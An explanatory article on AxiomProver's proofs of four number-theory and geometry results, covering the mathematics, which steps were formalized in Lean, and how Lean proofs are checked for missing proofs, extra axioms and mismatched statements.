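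This cover has a rotational symmetry that sends each layer to the next, which makes its functions easier to count than those on most surfaces. The symmetry let Chen and Gendron choose the independent functions so that three non-negative whole numbers describe each one. The three numbers add up to (k − 3)/2 and satisfy one condition on remainders. Two of them determine the third, and a change of variables turns the triples into the pairs (b₁, b₂). The number n represents the ratio of two of the orders, in the arithmetic of remainders after division by k.

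For k = 5 and a sphere with poles of order 2, 2 and 6, the halved orders are −1, −1 and −3. The first two are equal, so n = 1. Only the pair (2, 2) counts, so there is one independent function and the label is odd.

This reduction works when none of the half-orders shares a factor with k. It matters for all the other cases because one can build a sphere with many marked points by joining a three-point sphere to a sphere with one point fewer, and the labels add as odd and even numbers do. Most doughnuts reduce to a sphere and a doughnut with two marked points, and Chen and Gendron had found the label of the two-point doughnut without assuming any conjecture.

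They could work out any single case by counting pairs, but a general formula required knowing the parity of the count for every odd k and every permitted n. They therefore assumed the conjecture and marked the resulting theorems as conditional. For spheres with k prime, the label is always even if k leaves remainder 1 or 7 after division by 8. If k leaves remainder 3 or 5, the label is the parity of the number of marked points whose half-order is not a multiple of k. If the number of pairs had the wrong parity for some k, the formula would have been false for that k.

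### Turning the count into rounded fractions

In the discovery phase, AxiomProver found a link to Jacobi symbols and a way to write the count in terms of sums, without any of this geometry.

For a whole number a, the sum Fₖ(a) adds the fractions a/k, 2a/k and so on up to ma/k, after rounding each to the nearest whole number. No fraction falls exactly halfway between two whole numbers, because k is odd. As a formula, Fₖ(a) is the sum of ⌊(ai + m)/k⌋ for i from 1 to m.

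The equation that AxiomProver later proved in Lean is

Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n).

To see why it holds, we can compare the terms for a fixed b₁ in the two sums. One contains n × b₁/k and the other contains (n + 1) × b₁/k, which is larger by b₁/k. Since b₁/k is less than a half, the rounded value either stays the same or goes up by 1. It goes up exactly when adding b₁/k moves the fraction past a halfway point between two integers.

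Let b₂ be the remainder of n × b₁ after division by k. If b₂ is at most m, the fraction lies less than a half above a whole number, and adding b₁/k carries it past the halfway point exactly when b₁ + b₂ is at least m + 1, which is the condition for counting the pair. (If b₂ is 0, the condition fails because b₁ is at most m.) If b₂ is larger than m, the fraction is already past the halfway point and b₁/k is too small to carry it past the next one, and such pairs aren't counted in the conjecture. Each counted pair therefore adds 1 to the difference between the sums, and everything else adds 0.

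For k = 7 and n = 3, m is 3 and the calculation has three rows.

| b₁ | Remainder of 3 × b₁ | Does the pair count? | 3 × b₁/7, rounded | 4 × b₁/7, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Yes, 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | No, 6 is larger than 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Yes, 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 | 2 |

The rounded values add up to F₇(3) = 2 and F₇(4) = 4. Their difference is 2, which is the number of pairs.

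The argument never uses the condition that n and n + 1 share no factor with k, but the rest of the proof needs it.

### Finding the parity of the sums

The remaining step is to decide when Fₖ(a) is even. For this, the proof uses Jacobi symbols, which grew out of the study of the remainders that perfect squares can leave.

For an odd prime p and a whole number a that isn't a multiple of p, the Legendre symbol of a and p is +1 if some perfect square leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p, and −1 if none does. The Jacobi symbol extends this to any odd k that shares no factor with a, by multiplying the Legendre symbols of a and each prime in k's factorization. For a = 2 and k = 15, the Legendre symbols for 3 and 5 are both −1, so the Jacobi symbol is +1.

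Two classical lemmas give this symbol in terms of the fractions a/k, 2a/k, …, ma/k. In both, the symbol is +1 if a certain integer is even and −1 if it is odd. In Eisenstein's lemma, which applies when a is odd, that integer is the sum of the fractions after each is rounded down. In the Gauss–Schering lemma, it is the number of fractions whose fractional part is greater than 1/2.

Rounding a number to the nearest whole number is the same as rounding it down, then adding 1 if its fractional part is more than 1/2. So Fₖ(a) is Eisenstein's total plus the Gauss–Schering count. When a is odd, the total and the count have the same parity because both determine the same symbol, so their sum Fₖ(a) is even.

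If a is even, then a + k is odd, so Fₖ(a + k) is even by the previous argument. Replacing a with a + k adds i to the i-th fraction, which adds 1 + 2 + … + m to the sum, so Fₖ(a) has the same parity as 1 + 2 + … + m.

One of n and n + 1 is odd and the other is even. The odd one gives an even sum, and the even one gives a sum with the same parity as 1 + 2 + … + m. The difference between the two sums, Nₖ(n), therefore has the parity of 1 + 2 + … + m for every n. That total has the same parity as the number of odd terms in it. There are ⌊(m + 1)/2⌋ odd numbers from 1 to m, which equals ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ because m + 1 = (k + 1)/2. So Nₖ(n) has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋, which proves the conjecture.

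The case k = 5, n = 1 is small enough to check by hand. The fractions for F₅(2) are 2/5 and 4/5, which round to 0 and 1, so F₅(2) = 1. The fractions for F₅(1) are 1/5 and 2/5, which both round to 0, so F₅(1) = 0. The difference is 1, which matches the single pair (2, 2), and ⌊6/4⌋ is also 1.

The use of Jacobi symbols is easier to understand in hindsight. The Gauss–Schering lemma and the condition that b₂ is at most m both depend on whether a remainder lies in the upper or lower half of the range. But the conjecture also has a condition on b₁ + b₂, which has no counterpart in the lemma. Writing the count as a difference of two sums handles both conditions at once.

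Chen and colleagues say the system's part included identifying the classical lemmas, so the discovery was partly retrieval. That can still be very useful, because the Gauss–Schering lemma, though it dates from the nineteenth century, is less familiar than the version for primes. McAdam proves in *Quadratic reciprocity and the Jacobi symbol* that Gauss's lemma holds for Jacobi symbols, and adds that he had never seen this mentioned. A geometer with a counting problem would have had little reason to come across the lemma.

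### A shorter argument without the symbols

The Jacobi symbol no longer appears by the end of the proof. For odd a, the argument uses only the fact that the two lemmas give the same sign. This suggests that one could find the parity of Fₖ(a) without Jacobi symbols, and in fact a few lines are enough to do so.

Divide each multiple of a by k, but round the quotient to the nearest whole number, so that the leftover lies between −m and m. For k = 7 and a = 4 this gives

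- 4 = 7 × 1 − 3
- 8 = 7 × 1 + 1
- 12 = 7 × 2 − 2.

The quotients 1, 1 and 2 are the terms of F₇(4). Without their signs, the leftovers are 3, 1 and 2, the numbers from 1 to 3 in a different order. The same thing happens whenever a and k share no factor. If two leftovers agreed up to sign, k would divide the sum or difference of two different numbers between 1 and m, but both are too small to be divisible by k.

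Adding all m equations shows that a × (1 + 2 + … + m) has the same parity as Fₖ(a) + (1 + 2 + … + m), because neither signs nor multiplication by the odd number k affects parity. So Fₖ(a) is even when a is odd, and has the same parity as 1 + 2 + … + m when a is even. These are the two facts that the proof took from the classical lemmas.

The shortcut isn't new, since textbook proofs of Eisenstein's lemma contain much the same calculation. It takes little away from what AxiomProver found, because it starts from Fₖ and the hard part was presumably thinking of Fₖ. But it means that the proof, once found, is about as elementary as the statement, and it affects how much work it would have been to put the whole proof into Lean.

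### What went into Lean

AxiomProver's Lean proof of the equation (Lemma 2.5 of the parity paper) is short, at 149 lines according to wal.sh's *Lean 4.26.0 on FreeBSD 15.0-RELEASE*, a personal page by someone outside Axiom who built the files in February. The main lemmas listed there follow the argument above. One rewrites the count as a sum over b₁, another does the same for the difference between the two sums, and another replaces rounded terms with a quantity that is 1 or 0.

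The steps of the result divide as follows.

| Step | Where it came from | In Axiom's Lean proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the geometry to a count of pairs | Chen and Gendron | No |
| Conjecturing the parity of the count | Chen and Gendron, from numerical evidence | No |
| Linking the count to Jacobi symbols and to Fₖ | AxiomProver, discovery phase | No |
| Proving Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n) | AxiomProver, with the Lean proof in the Lean phase | Yes |
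| Eisenstein's lemma and the Gauss–Schering lemma | The literature | No |
| Deducing the parity of Fₖ and the conjecture | AxiomProver, discovery phase, using the two lemmas | No |
| Deciding how much to formalize | People | Not applicable |

The entries for the discovery phase are based on the account by Chen and colleagues, who credit AxiomProver with the whole proof. However, people wrote the version in the paper and may have filled in or rearranged details.

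Axiom left out the classical lemmas because they were well established and the team wanted to test whether the system could discover new proofs, not build up the library.

The Lean community's *Lemmas of Gauss and Eisenstein*, a file in Mathlib, contains both lemmas only for the Legendre symbol, where the modulus is prime. Chen and Gendron's conjecture also covers composite values of k such as 9, 15 and 21, which require the versions for Jacobi symbols. Proofs exist in print. For example, Chan and Chua derive the Gauss–Schering lemma from the reciprocity law for Jacobi symbols in *The quadratic reciprocity law and the Gauss–Schering lemma*. But a person or AxiomProver would have had to translate such a proof into Lean.

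The gap looks smaller without the symbols. The shorter argument uses only the fact that the leftovers are the numbers from 1 to m in some order. The same Mathlib file has this fact for primes, and the proof for general odd k takes a couple of sentences on paper. A Lean proof of the full conjecture would probably have been a modest job compared with AxiomProver's long proof for regular primes. But formalizing Chen and Gendron's geometric theorems about k-differentials would require canonical covers and much else, and nobody could reasonably have expected that from a test of this kind.

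Leaving out the lemmas was defensible, but it meant that Lean checked only the part of the proof that remained after the discovery, even though Axiom wanted to test discovery. The Lean file contains an equation between a count and two sums, without Jacobi symbols or ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. The unformalized part takes about a page, and a number theorist can check it in minutes.

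### Gaps in the account of the discovery phase

It's harder to establish who did what in the discovery phase, because readers have only the paper's short description of it.

Chen and colleagues don't specify the form of AxiomProver's first output. It could have been a complete proof in ordinary prose, an outline, or an unfinished attempt in Lean that contained the main idea. If it was a complete proof, the mathematicians only had to check it and rewrite it for readers. If it was an outline, the mathematicians may have contributed routine steps to the proof, such as the treatment of even a.

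They also don't name the person who checked that output. Somebody must have read the argument before the Lean phase, since asking for a proof of the equation makes sense only if the rest of the argument works. Axiom's mathematicians could easily have done this, since the classical lemmas are close to Ono's field. The reader checked the decisive idea by reading the proof in the ordinary way, without help from the Lean kernel.

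The choice of the equation as the target for Lean is also only partly explained. People decided not to ask for the classical lemmas, and they wrote the task file. But AxiomProver may already have stated the equation as a separate lemma in its first output, in which case people just passed it back. Or they may have extracted it from a longer argument. That would have been a small piece of mathematical work in its own right, because the extracted statement had to be true, self-contained and easy to express with what Mathlib already had.

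## Finding the proofs for Fel's conjecture, dead ends and regular primes

In the other three experiments, AxiomProver's Lean proof covered the whole question people gave it. There was no separate discovery phase, so the published Lean files contain both the main ideas and the routine steps.

People wrote the proofs printed in the papers after AxiomProver had produced its Lean code, by working out what the code does and explaining it for mathematicians. They were free to shorten, reorder or replace steps. In the regular-primes paper, they warn that the system's proofs don't look like the printed one at first glance. An elegant step in print may therefore be a human idea, and crediting it to AxiomProver requires some evidence about the Lean file.

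### Fel's conjecture

With coins of 3 and 5, the missing amounts are 1, 2, 4 and 7. Fel's formula uses their power sums: G₀ = 4 counts them, G₁ = 14 adds them up, G₂ = 70 adds up their squares, and so on. In full, the conjecture is

Kₚ = Σ C(p, r) × Tₚ₋ᵣ(σ) × Gᵣ + 2ᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1) × Tₚ₊₁(δ),

where r runs from 0 to p and C(p, r) is a binomial coefficient. The symbol σ stands for the power sums of the coin values, here σ₁ = 3 + 5 = 8, σ₂ = 9 + 25 = 34 and so on. The symbol δ stands for the adjusted values δₖ = (σₖ − 1)/2ᵏ.

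The measurements Kₚ come from the Hilbert numerator, so a proof has to connect that polynomial to the missing amounts. One connection is almost immediate, because every whole amount is either payable or missing. Let H(z) be the series with a term zˢ for every payable amount s, and let Φ(z) be the same for the missing amounts, here z + z² + z⁴ + z⁷. Together they contain every power of z exactly once, so they add up to 1 + z + z² + …, which is 1/(1 − z). Let P(z) be the product with one factor per coin, here (1 − z³)(1 − z⁵). The Hilbert numerator Q(z) is P(z) × H(z), and therefore

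Q(z) = P(z)/(1 − z) − P(z) × Φ(z).

This holds for any set of coins. But the amounts appear in it as exponents, while Fel's formula needs sums of their powers. The proof in *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* gets from one to the other by replacing z with eᵗ. The term z⁷ becomes

e⁷ᵗ = 1 + 7t + 7²t²/2! + 7³t³/3! + …

and Φ(z) becomes 4 + 14t + 70t²/2! + …, with the power sums G₀, G₁ and G₂ as coefficients. Mathematicians call a series written in this way, with the factorials split off, an exponential generating function. Each part of the identity for Q(z) turns into one of the ingredients of Fel's conjecture.

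| Part of the identity | What it becomes when z = eᵗ | What the coefficients give |
|---|---|---|
| Q(z) | The series for the syzygy power sums, up to sign and constant term | The measurements Kₚ |
| Φ(z) | The series for the missing amounts | The power sums Gᵣ |
| P(z) | A known factor times a series A(t) | The polynomials Tₙ(σ) |
| P(z)/(1 − z) | A known factor times a series B(t) | The polynomials Tₙ(δ), multiplied by 2ⁿ |

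The series A(t) has one factor (eᵈᵗ − 1)/(dt) for each coin value d, and B(t) is A(t) multiplied by t/(eᵗ − 1). For m coins, comparing the coefficients of tᵐ⁺ᵖ on both sides gives Fel's formula for Kₚ.

For coins of 3 and 5, m is 2, so K₀ comes from the coefficient of t². The Hilbert numerator Q(z) is 1 − z¹⁵, so 1 − Q(eᵗ) = e¹⁵ᵗ, and its t² coefficient is 15²/2 = 112.5. Dividing by the product of the coins gives K₀ = 112.5/15 = 7.5. A(t) begins 1 + 4t and t/(eᵗ − 1) begins 1 − t/2, so B(t) begins 1 + 7t/2. Fel's formula adds 7/2 to the number of missing amounts, which is 4, and gives the same value, 7.5.

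The next measurement, K₁, is a better test because it uses more of the formula. Calculating it from e¹⁵ᵗ gives 15²/6 = 37.5. In Fel's formula, the sum gives 14 + 4 × 4 = 30 and the δ term gives 7.5, which also total 37.5.

For two coins, K₀ is half their product, so we can solve the formula for K₀ to find the number of missing amounts, (d₁ − 1)(d₂ − 1)/2. For 3 and 5, that is 2 × 4/2 = 4. This count is a classical result from the nineteenth century, and Fel's conjecture extends it by giving an equation of the same kind for every power sum and every number of coins.

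The δ term takes the most care. Subtracting 1 from every σₖ amounts to removing a coin worth 1, which would contribute the factor (eᵗ − 1)/t to A(t). Dividing A(t) by that factor gives B(t). The printed proof justifies this by introducing m new quantities whose power sums are σₖ − 1, but these may not exist. For coins of 3 and 5, two numbers would have to add up to 7, with squares adding up to 33 and cubes adding up to 151, but the first two conditions force the cubes to add up to 175. Axiom's mathematicians acknowledge the problem in parentheses and suggest using infinitely many variables or cutting the series off at a suitable power. A reader will accept that suggestion, but a Lean proof has to carry out the repair in full or find a way around it.

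Some evidence suggests that the printed proof and the Lean file share the same main idea. Axiom Math says the lemmas AxiomProver generated are about series expansions, products and extracting coefficients, which are also the main steps of the printed proof. According to the same post, the system reused Mathlib's material on formal power series when it formalized the conjecture in Lean.

AxiomProver started from the conjecture and a list of definitions, and produced the formal statement, the plan of the proof and every lemma. Axiom's post suggests that the list already defined the T polynomials through A(t). If so, people had supplied one row of the table above, and the system still had to find the other translations and combine them.

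People also wrote a script for the worked examples in *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups*. According to the notes with the paper's Lean files, AxiomProver neither wrote nor used the script. Axiom's announcement prominently features earlier human work linking the T polynomials to Ramanujan's Lost Notebook, but the proof of Fel's conjecture doesn't use that work.

### Dead ends

The density formula that Chen and colleagues print for base 10 is

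c = Σ ± Π (1 − νₚ(S)/p²).

The sum runs over the 1,024 sets S of digits, with a minus sign if S has an odd number of digits, and the product runs over all primes p. Here νₚ(S) is the number of remainders of n after division by p² for which p² divides n or one of the numbers made by appending a digit from S to n.

The sum comes from inclusion–exclusion, a standard way of correcting for double counting. Let s(n) be 1 if n is square-free and 0 otherwise. Then

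s(n) × (1 − s(10n)) × (1 − s(10n + 1)) × … × (1 − s(10n + 9))

is 1 if n is a dead end and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying out the ten brackets gives 1,024 terms, one for each set of digits. Adding up a single term over all n up to X amounts to an easier count: how often are n and its extensions by the digits in S all square-free?

The product over primes gives that share. For the prime 7, if S contains only the digit 1, 49 must divide neither n nor 10n + 1. It divides 10n + 1 exactly when n leaves remainder 44 on division by 49, as in 441 = 9 × 49. This rules out the remainders 0 and 44, so the prime 7 contributes the factor 47/49. Each further non-zero digit in S rules out one more remainder, but the digit 0 rules out none, because 49 divides 10n only if it divides n. The same rule holds for all larger primes.

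The primes 2, 3 and 5 need separate treatment:

- 4 divides the extensions by 0, 4 and 8 if n is even, and those by 2 and 6 if n is odd. It never divides an extension by an odd digit.
- 9 divides the extension by 9 exactly when it divides the extension by 0, which happens only if 9 divides n.
- 25 can divide only the extensions by 0 and 5.

By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainder of n after division by 4, for example, gives no information about its remainder after division by 49, so the factors can be multiplied as for independent events. This covers any finite number of primes. For the rest, the printed proof chooses a cut-off z. The numbers that fail only because of the square of a prime above z make up a share of at most about 11/z, apart from an error that is small compared with X. This share tends to zero when z grows slowly with X.

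One can see roughly why the density is near one in a billion without evaluating the formula. Suppose n is even but not divisible by 4, which is true of a quarter of whole numbers. Then 4 divides the extensions by 0, 4 and 8. If n also ends in 2 or 7, as a fifth of numbers do, 25 divides the extension by 5. For five of the nine possible remainders when n is divided by 9, 9 divides one of the extensions by 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. All three conditions hold for 1/4 × 1/5 × 5/9 = 1/36 of whole numbers, which leaves five digits. The extension by each of these must be divisible by the square of a different prime, 7 or larger.

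Adding the chances for all choices of five such primes, and all 120 ways of matching them to the digits, gives about 4.4 × 10⁻⁸. One thirty-sixth of that is 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. The estimate double-counts some cases and leaves out rarer patterns that need six large primes, but it is within about 6% of the exact value, 1.317 × 10⁻⁹. The known eighteen-digit dead end has this pattern: 4, 9 and 25 account for some of the digits, and the squares of 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 account for the other five.

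In the random model, the density in base b is 6/π² × (1 − 6/π²)ᵇ, so each additional digit multiplies it by about 0.39. Chen and colleagues list the true densities, which fall much faster.

| Base | Density in the random model | True density | Factor by which the model is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.35 × 10⁻² | 4.13 × 10⁻² | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.66 × 10⁻² | 9.45 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5.63 × 10⁻³ | 8.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 69 |
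| 7 | 8.66 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 280 |
| 10 | 5.22 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.32 × 10⁻⁹ | 40,000 |

AxiomProver found the formula and proved it from the question alone, although Mirsky had already done so in 1947. The notes that Chen and colleagues published with the Lean files don't describe how the Lean proof works. But if the formula in problem.lean is a signed sum over sets of digits, like the printed one, AxiomProver must have used some form of inclusion–exclusion, because that method produces such sums.

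The paper proves the theorem in full for base 10, then sketches the changes needed for a general base. The Lean proof is more complete on this point. The question in the input file was about every base from 2 upwards, so the proof had to cover them all, including the awkward cases where a prime divides the base.

The printed theorem goes beyond the question in two other ways. It gives an explicit error bound, a constant times X/√(log X), while the question required only an error that becomes negligible compared with X. The paper also describes the density as positive in every base. This is true and can be proved with the Chinese remainder theorem, but it isn't obvious from a sum of 1,024 terms with alternating signs, and the printed proof doesn't show it. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the Lean theorem includes either addition.

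The decimals are also human work, as far as the paper shows. The calculation is manageable because, from 7 upwards, the factors depend only on how many non-zero digits S contains, which leaves very few different infinite products. These converge quickly when rewritten with logarithms.

### Regular primes

The regular-primes theorem limits how many primes can fail the weaker version of Kummer's test. For a prime p, this version checks the numerators of B₂, B₄, B₆ and so on only up to the index √p/(log p)^α, where log is the natural logarithm.

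For α = 0.51 and p = 691, the limit is √691/(log 691)^0.51, or about 10.09, so the test stops at B₁₀. Ignoring signs, the numerators up to that point are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5. None is divisible by 691, so 691 passes. But the next Bernoulli number, B₁₂, is −691/2730, so 691 fails Kummer's full test and is irregular despite being partially regular.

The smallest irregular prime is 37, which divides the numerator of B₃₂, as *The Bernoulli number page* records. The only others below 100 are 59 and 67, according to *Kummer's Criterion*, a Lean project by other people. All three pass the weaker test, which covers only B₂ = 1/6 for primes this small. Kummer's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs the full test, so the new theorem doesn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem for any exponent.

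The proof factors the Bernoulli numerators instead of testing the primes one at a time. For α = 0.51, the test for each prime up to 3,700 goes no further than B₂₀. The ten numerators from B₂ to B₂₀ are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 691, 7, 3617, 43867 and 174611. The last is 283 × 617, so only seven primes divide any of them, and at most seven of the 516 primes up to 3,700 can fail. Only 3617 does. It divides the numerator of B₁₆, and its test goes up to B₂₀.

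For a general X, let m be the largest index the test reaches for primes up to X. Every failing prime, apart from a few small ones that don't affect the result, divides the product of the numerators up to about index m. The proof therefore bounds the size of this product to show that it has few different prime factors.

A formula of Euler's gives the size of each Bernoulli number:

|B₂ₖ| = 2 × (2k)! × ζ(2k)/(2π)²ᵏ.

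Here ζ(2k) is the sum 1 + 1/2²ᵏ + 1/3²ᵏ + …, which is very close to 1 for large k, so the factorial determines the growth. The numerator is the fraction multiplied by its denominator, which the von Staudt–Clausen theorem gives exactly as the product of all primes q for which q − 1 divides 2k. For B₁₂ these primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, so the denominator is 2,730. These two facts imply that the logarithm of the product of numerators is at most a constant times m² log m.

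The rest of the argument uses the fact that a number with r different prime factors is at least r!, so only a very large number can have many of them. Here the number of prime factors is at most a constant times (m² log m)/log m, which is m². Since m is at most √X/(log X)^α, at most a constant times X/(log X)^(2α) primes up to X can fail. For α greater than 1/2, this is a share of the primes up to X that tends to zero as X grows.

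AxiomProver proved this theorem from its statement and a list of definitions, without help during the run. The longest parts of the Lean file aren't necessarily where the ideas are. More than 1,000 of its roughly 3,500 lines go to the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which dates from 1840 and would take a mathematician almost no time. AxiomProver had to prove it formally because it couldn't just cite a textbook. Mathlib now contains a proof, which follows a 1934 paper by Rado, so this step would probably take far fewer lines today.

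Axiom's accounts differ on whether AxiomProver needed the prime number theorem. In its post for general readers, Axiom Math lists the theorem among the tools the system had to use, and says the system took it from Mathlib. According to the notes Chen and colleagues published with the Lean files, people supplied a formalization of the theorem only in separate experiments, and the system didn't end up needing it. The mathematics supports the notes, because the comparison with r! is enough to limit the number of prime factors without a precise count of the primes. Even the final step, from a bound on the failures to "almost all primes", needs only a rough lower bound on the number of primes, which Chebyshev proved decades before anyone proved the prime number theorem.

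### The second regular-primes run

In one of the separate experiments, AxiomProver found that the constant 10 works for every α above 1/2. The printed proof doesn't lead to this constant. It multiplies several unspecified constants together and enlarges the result at the end to cover exceptional cases. The only proof of the sharper result is in the Lean files.

The second run also differed from the main run in proving the bound on the denominators directly, without first proving the von Staudt–Clausen theorem. The theorem gives the exact denominator, but the argument needs only an upper limit. The second run shows that the main run's long derivation wasn't necessary and that the system wasn't tied to one proof.

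An explicit constant lets us calculate how large X must be before the theorem is informative. For α = 1, the bound 10X/(log X)² drops below the number of primes up to X before X reaches 10,000. For α = 0.51, the corresponding bound stays above the number of primes until log X is about 10⁵⁰, when X has more than 10⁴⁹ digits. Until then, the bound would allow every prime to fail. The theorem is still true for such values of α, but it describes the limit and gives no information about any prime that anyone could write down.

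Unlike the main theorem, this sharper result can't be credited to the statement alone, because people had given the system additional tools. Chen and colleagues name only one of them, the formalization of the prime number theorem, and the system didn't use it. They don't say whether another tool helped, whether people had asked for an explicit constant, or how many experiments they ran. The result may have come from better resources, a different request or another attempt.

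### What people derived from the regular-primes theorem

Most of the paper's wider claims concern class groups. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. Adding a p-th root of unity (a complex number whose p-th power is 1) to the whole numbers can break this uniqueness, and the class group measures by how much. Kummer called a prime p regular if it doesn't divide the size of this class group.

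The part of the class group that matters for p splits into p − 1 pieces, numbered from 0 to p − 2. Jacques Herbrand proved in 1932 that piece p − 2k is trivial if p doesn't divide the numerator of B₂ₖ. Ribet proved the converse in 1976. For example, 37 divides the numerator of B₃₂, so piece 5 is not trivial for p = 37. These odd-numbered pieces are fairly well understood, but the even-numbered ones are much harder. Piece 0 is known to be trivial, and the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture is that all the other even-numbered pieces are trivial too, for every odd prime.

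People connected the new theorem to this conjecture in two steps. If a prime passes the weaker test, the corresponding odd pieces are trivial by Herbrand's theorem. Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt's 1958 reflection principle then implies that piece 2k is trivial whenever piece p − 2k is. So for almost all primes, the even pieces are trivial up to the index where the test stops.

Another corollary concerns modular forms, highly symmetric functions whose coefficients often contain information about whole numbers. In a famous example, Ramanujan studied a sequence τ(1), τ(2), τ(3) and so on, the coefficients of a kind of modular form called a cusp form. When divided by the prime 691, τ(n) always leaves the same remainder as the sum of the eleventh powers of the divisors of n, which is a coefficient of another kind of modular form, an Eisenstein series. For instance, τ(2) is −24 and the sum is 1 +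 2¹¹ = 2,049, so they differ by 2,073, which is 3 × 691. The remainders match because 691 divides the numerator of B₁₂. For almost all primes, the new theorem rules out such matches within the range of the test. People drew similar consequences for p-adic L-functions and algebraic K-groups.

AxiomProver took no part in these deductions. The paper's abstract is a little unclear about this because it defines partial regularity through class groups, mentions the version with numerators as equivalent, and then describes the theorem as fully formalized. Only the version with numerators is in Lean, and the equivalence depends on the Herbrand–Ribet theorem.

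Formalizing the class-group version in Lean would be a much larger project. *Kummer's Criterion* provides part of what is needed by connecting the full Bernoulli test with the size of the class group. Together with an earlier Lean project on regular primes, it yields Fermat's Last Theorem for every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. But Kummer's criterion treats the class group as a whole. The corollary about even pieces needs Herbrand's theorem, which treats each piece separately, and Leopoldt's reflection principle.

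## Checking the proofs

Anyone who wants to rely on one of the four results needs answers to four questions, and Lean answers only one of them.

- Does the formal proof establish the formal statement? Lean's kernel decides this.
- Does the formal statement mean what the paper claims? People have to read both and compare them.
- Are the steps outside Lean correct? People have to check them or rely on published proofs.
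- Is the result new? People have to know the literature or search it.

These questions have to be answered separately. In its February post on Fel's conjecture, Axiom Math says the proof counts "only because Lean's checker accepts it". That acceptance shows that the formal proof works, but it doesn't answer the other questions, such as whether the result is new. The dead-ends formula also passed Lean's check, but Mirsky had already published the result in 1947.

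### What the technical checks rule out

In the July 2026 version of the parity paper, Chen and colleagues list the checks they ran on solution.lean, each of which can catch something the others miss. The file compiles in Lean 4.26.0, the main theorem doesn't depend on `sorry`, and its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. They also used AXLE, Axiom's free toolkit for Lean, to confirm that the file proves the statement in problem.lean.

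If a file compiles, Lean can read all of it and the kernel has accepted the proofs in it. But Lean also compiles files with missing proofs. If `sorry` replaces the proof of the theorem about even numbers, Lean gives a warning but no error. In a long file, the missing proof may belong to a minor lemma far from the main theorem, so checking the last few lines isn't enough.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib relies on three:

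- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has at least one.
- `Quot.sound` lets people treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

Whoever writes a file can add more axioms, including this one:

```lean
axiom wishful (P : Prop) : P
```

This line declares every statement true, so a file containing it could "prove" that 1 = 2 in a single step, without any `sorry`, and still compile. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, however indirectly, so it would reveal this one. It also reveals any use of `sorry`, which Lean treats internally as an axiom.

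A file can pass all these checks and still prove the wrong theorem. Suppose solution.lean defined both the number of pairs and the sums Fₖ to be 0. The main theorem would look the same, but its proof would only have to show that 0 = 0 − 0. To rule this out, someone has to compare the theorem and its definitions with those in problem.lean.

AXLE and comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, both automate this comparison. The *comparator* page of Axiom Math's AXLE documentation describes the tool as slower and more thorough than AXLE's own check. Comparator takes one module that states the problem and another that solves it. According to the instructions from Lean's developers, users can also have a second kernel, nanoda, check the proof. This guards against bugs in Lean's kernel, since a false proof would have to get past two separately written programs.

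Comparator also has the advantage that Axiom didn't write it. Axiom's documentation for AXLE cites a six-author paper about the toolkit, and three of the six (Jimmy Xin, Alex Schneidman and Chris Cummins) also signed the Fel and regular-primes papers. That's no reason to distrust AXLE, but an outside check gives a sceptical reader more confidence. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses comparator to verify submitted solutions.

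The notes with the files for *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* give the command for running comparator on Linux. Chen and colleagues do the same for the regular-primes files, with a separate command for the sharper result from the second run. As of May 2026, their notes with the dead-ends files had no such instructions.

AxiomProver wrote both problem.lean and solution.lean, so the two tools compare one of its files with another. If it had misstated the question in problem.lean and then correctly proved that wrong statement, both tools would still report success, so somebody has to read problem.lean to check that it states the question correctly.

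### Reading the parity theorem

Chen and colleagues make this easier for the parity paper by printing the formal statement in an appendix. With shorter names, the theorem reads:

```lean
theorem main_theorem (k n : ℕ) (hk : 3 ≤ k) (hodd : Odd k)
    (_hn : Nat.Coprime n k) (_hn1 : Nat.Coprime (n + 1) k) :
    (N k n : ℤ) = (F k (n + 1) : ℤ) - (F k n : ℤ)
```

Everything before the last colon in the second line is an assumption: k is odd and at least 3, and neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. The third line is the equation Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n).

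To know whether it is the right equation, a reader also has to look at the definitions. N counts pairs of whole numbers from 1 to m, where m is (k − 1)/2. It uses the same two conditions as Chen and Gendron, with the symbol `%` for the remainder after division. The definition of F, with m written out, amounts to:

```lean
def F (k a : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 ((k - 1) / 2), (a * i + (k - 1) / 2) / k
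```

`Finset.Icc 1 m` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to m. The paper's formula for Fₖ(a) rounds each fraction down. The Lean version needs no rounding symbol because Lean drops the remainder when it divides one natural number by another. For k = 7 and a = 4, the three terms are 7/7, 11/7 and 15/7, which Lean evaluates as 1, 1 and 2. They add up to 4, the value of F₇(4) in the worked example above.

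The theorem would be false with ordinary fractions. For k = 7, the difference between Fₖ(n + 1) and Fₖ(n) would be 1/7 + 2/7 + 3/7 = 6/7 for every n, which can't be a number of pairs.

Subtraction needs similar care. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean evaluates 3 − 4 as 0 if both are natural numbers. For k = 7 and n = 4 there are no pairs to count, and F₇(5) and F₇(4) are both 4, so the equation is 0 = 4 − 4. If F₇(5) had been 3, the equation would still have held in the natural numbers, because 3 − 4 would also have been 0. The symbol ℤ prevents this by turning each quantity into an integer, so that 3 − 4 is −1. Lean converts the two sums before it subtracts them. If it converted only the result, the negative value would already have become 0.

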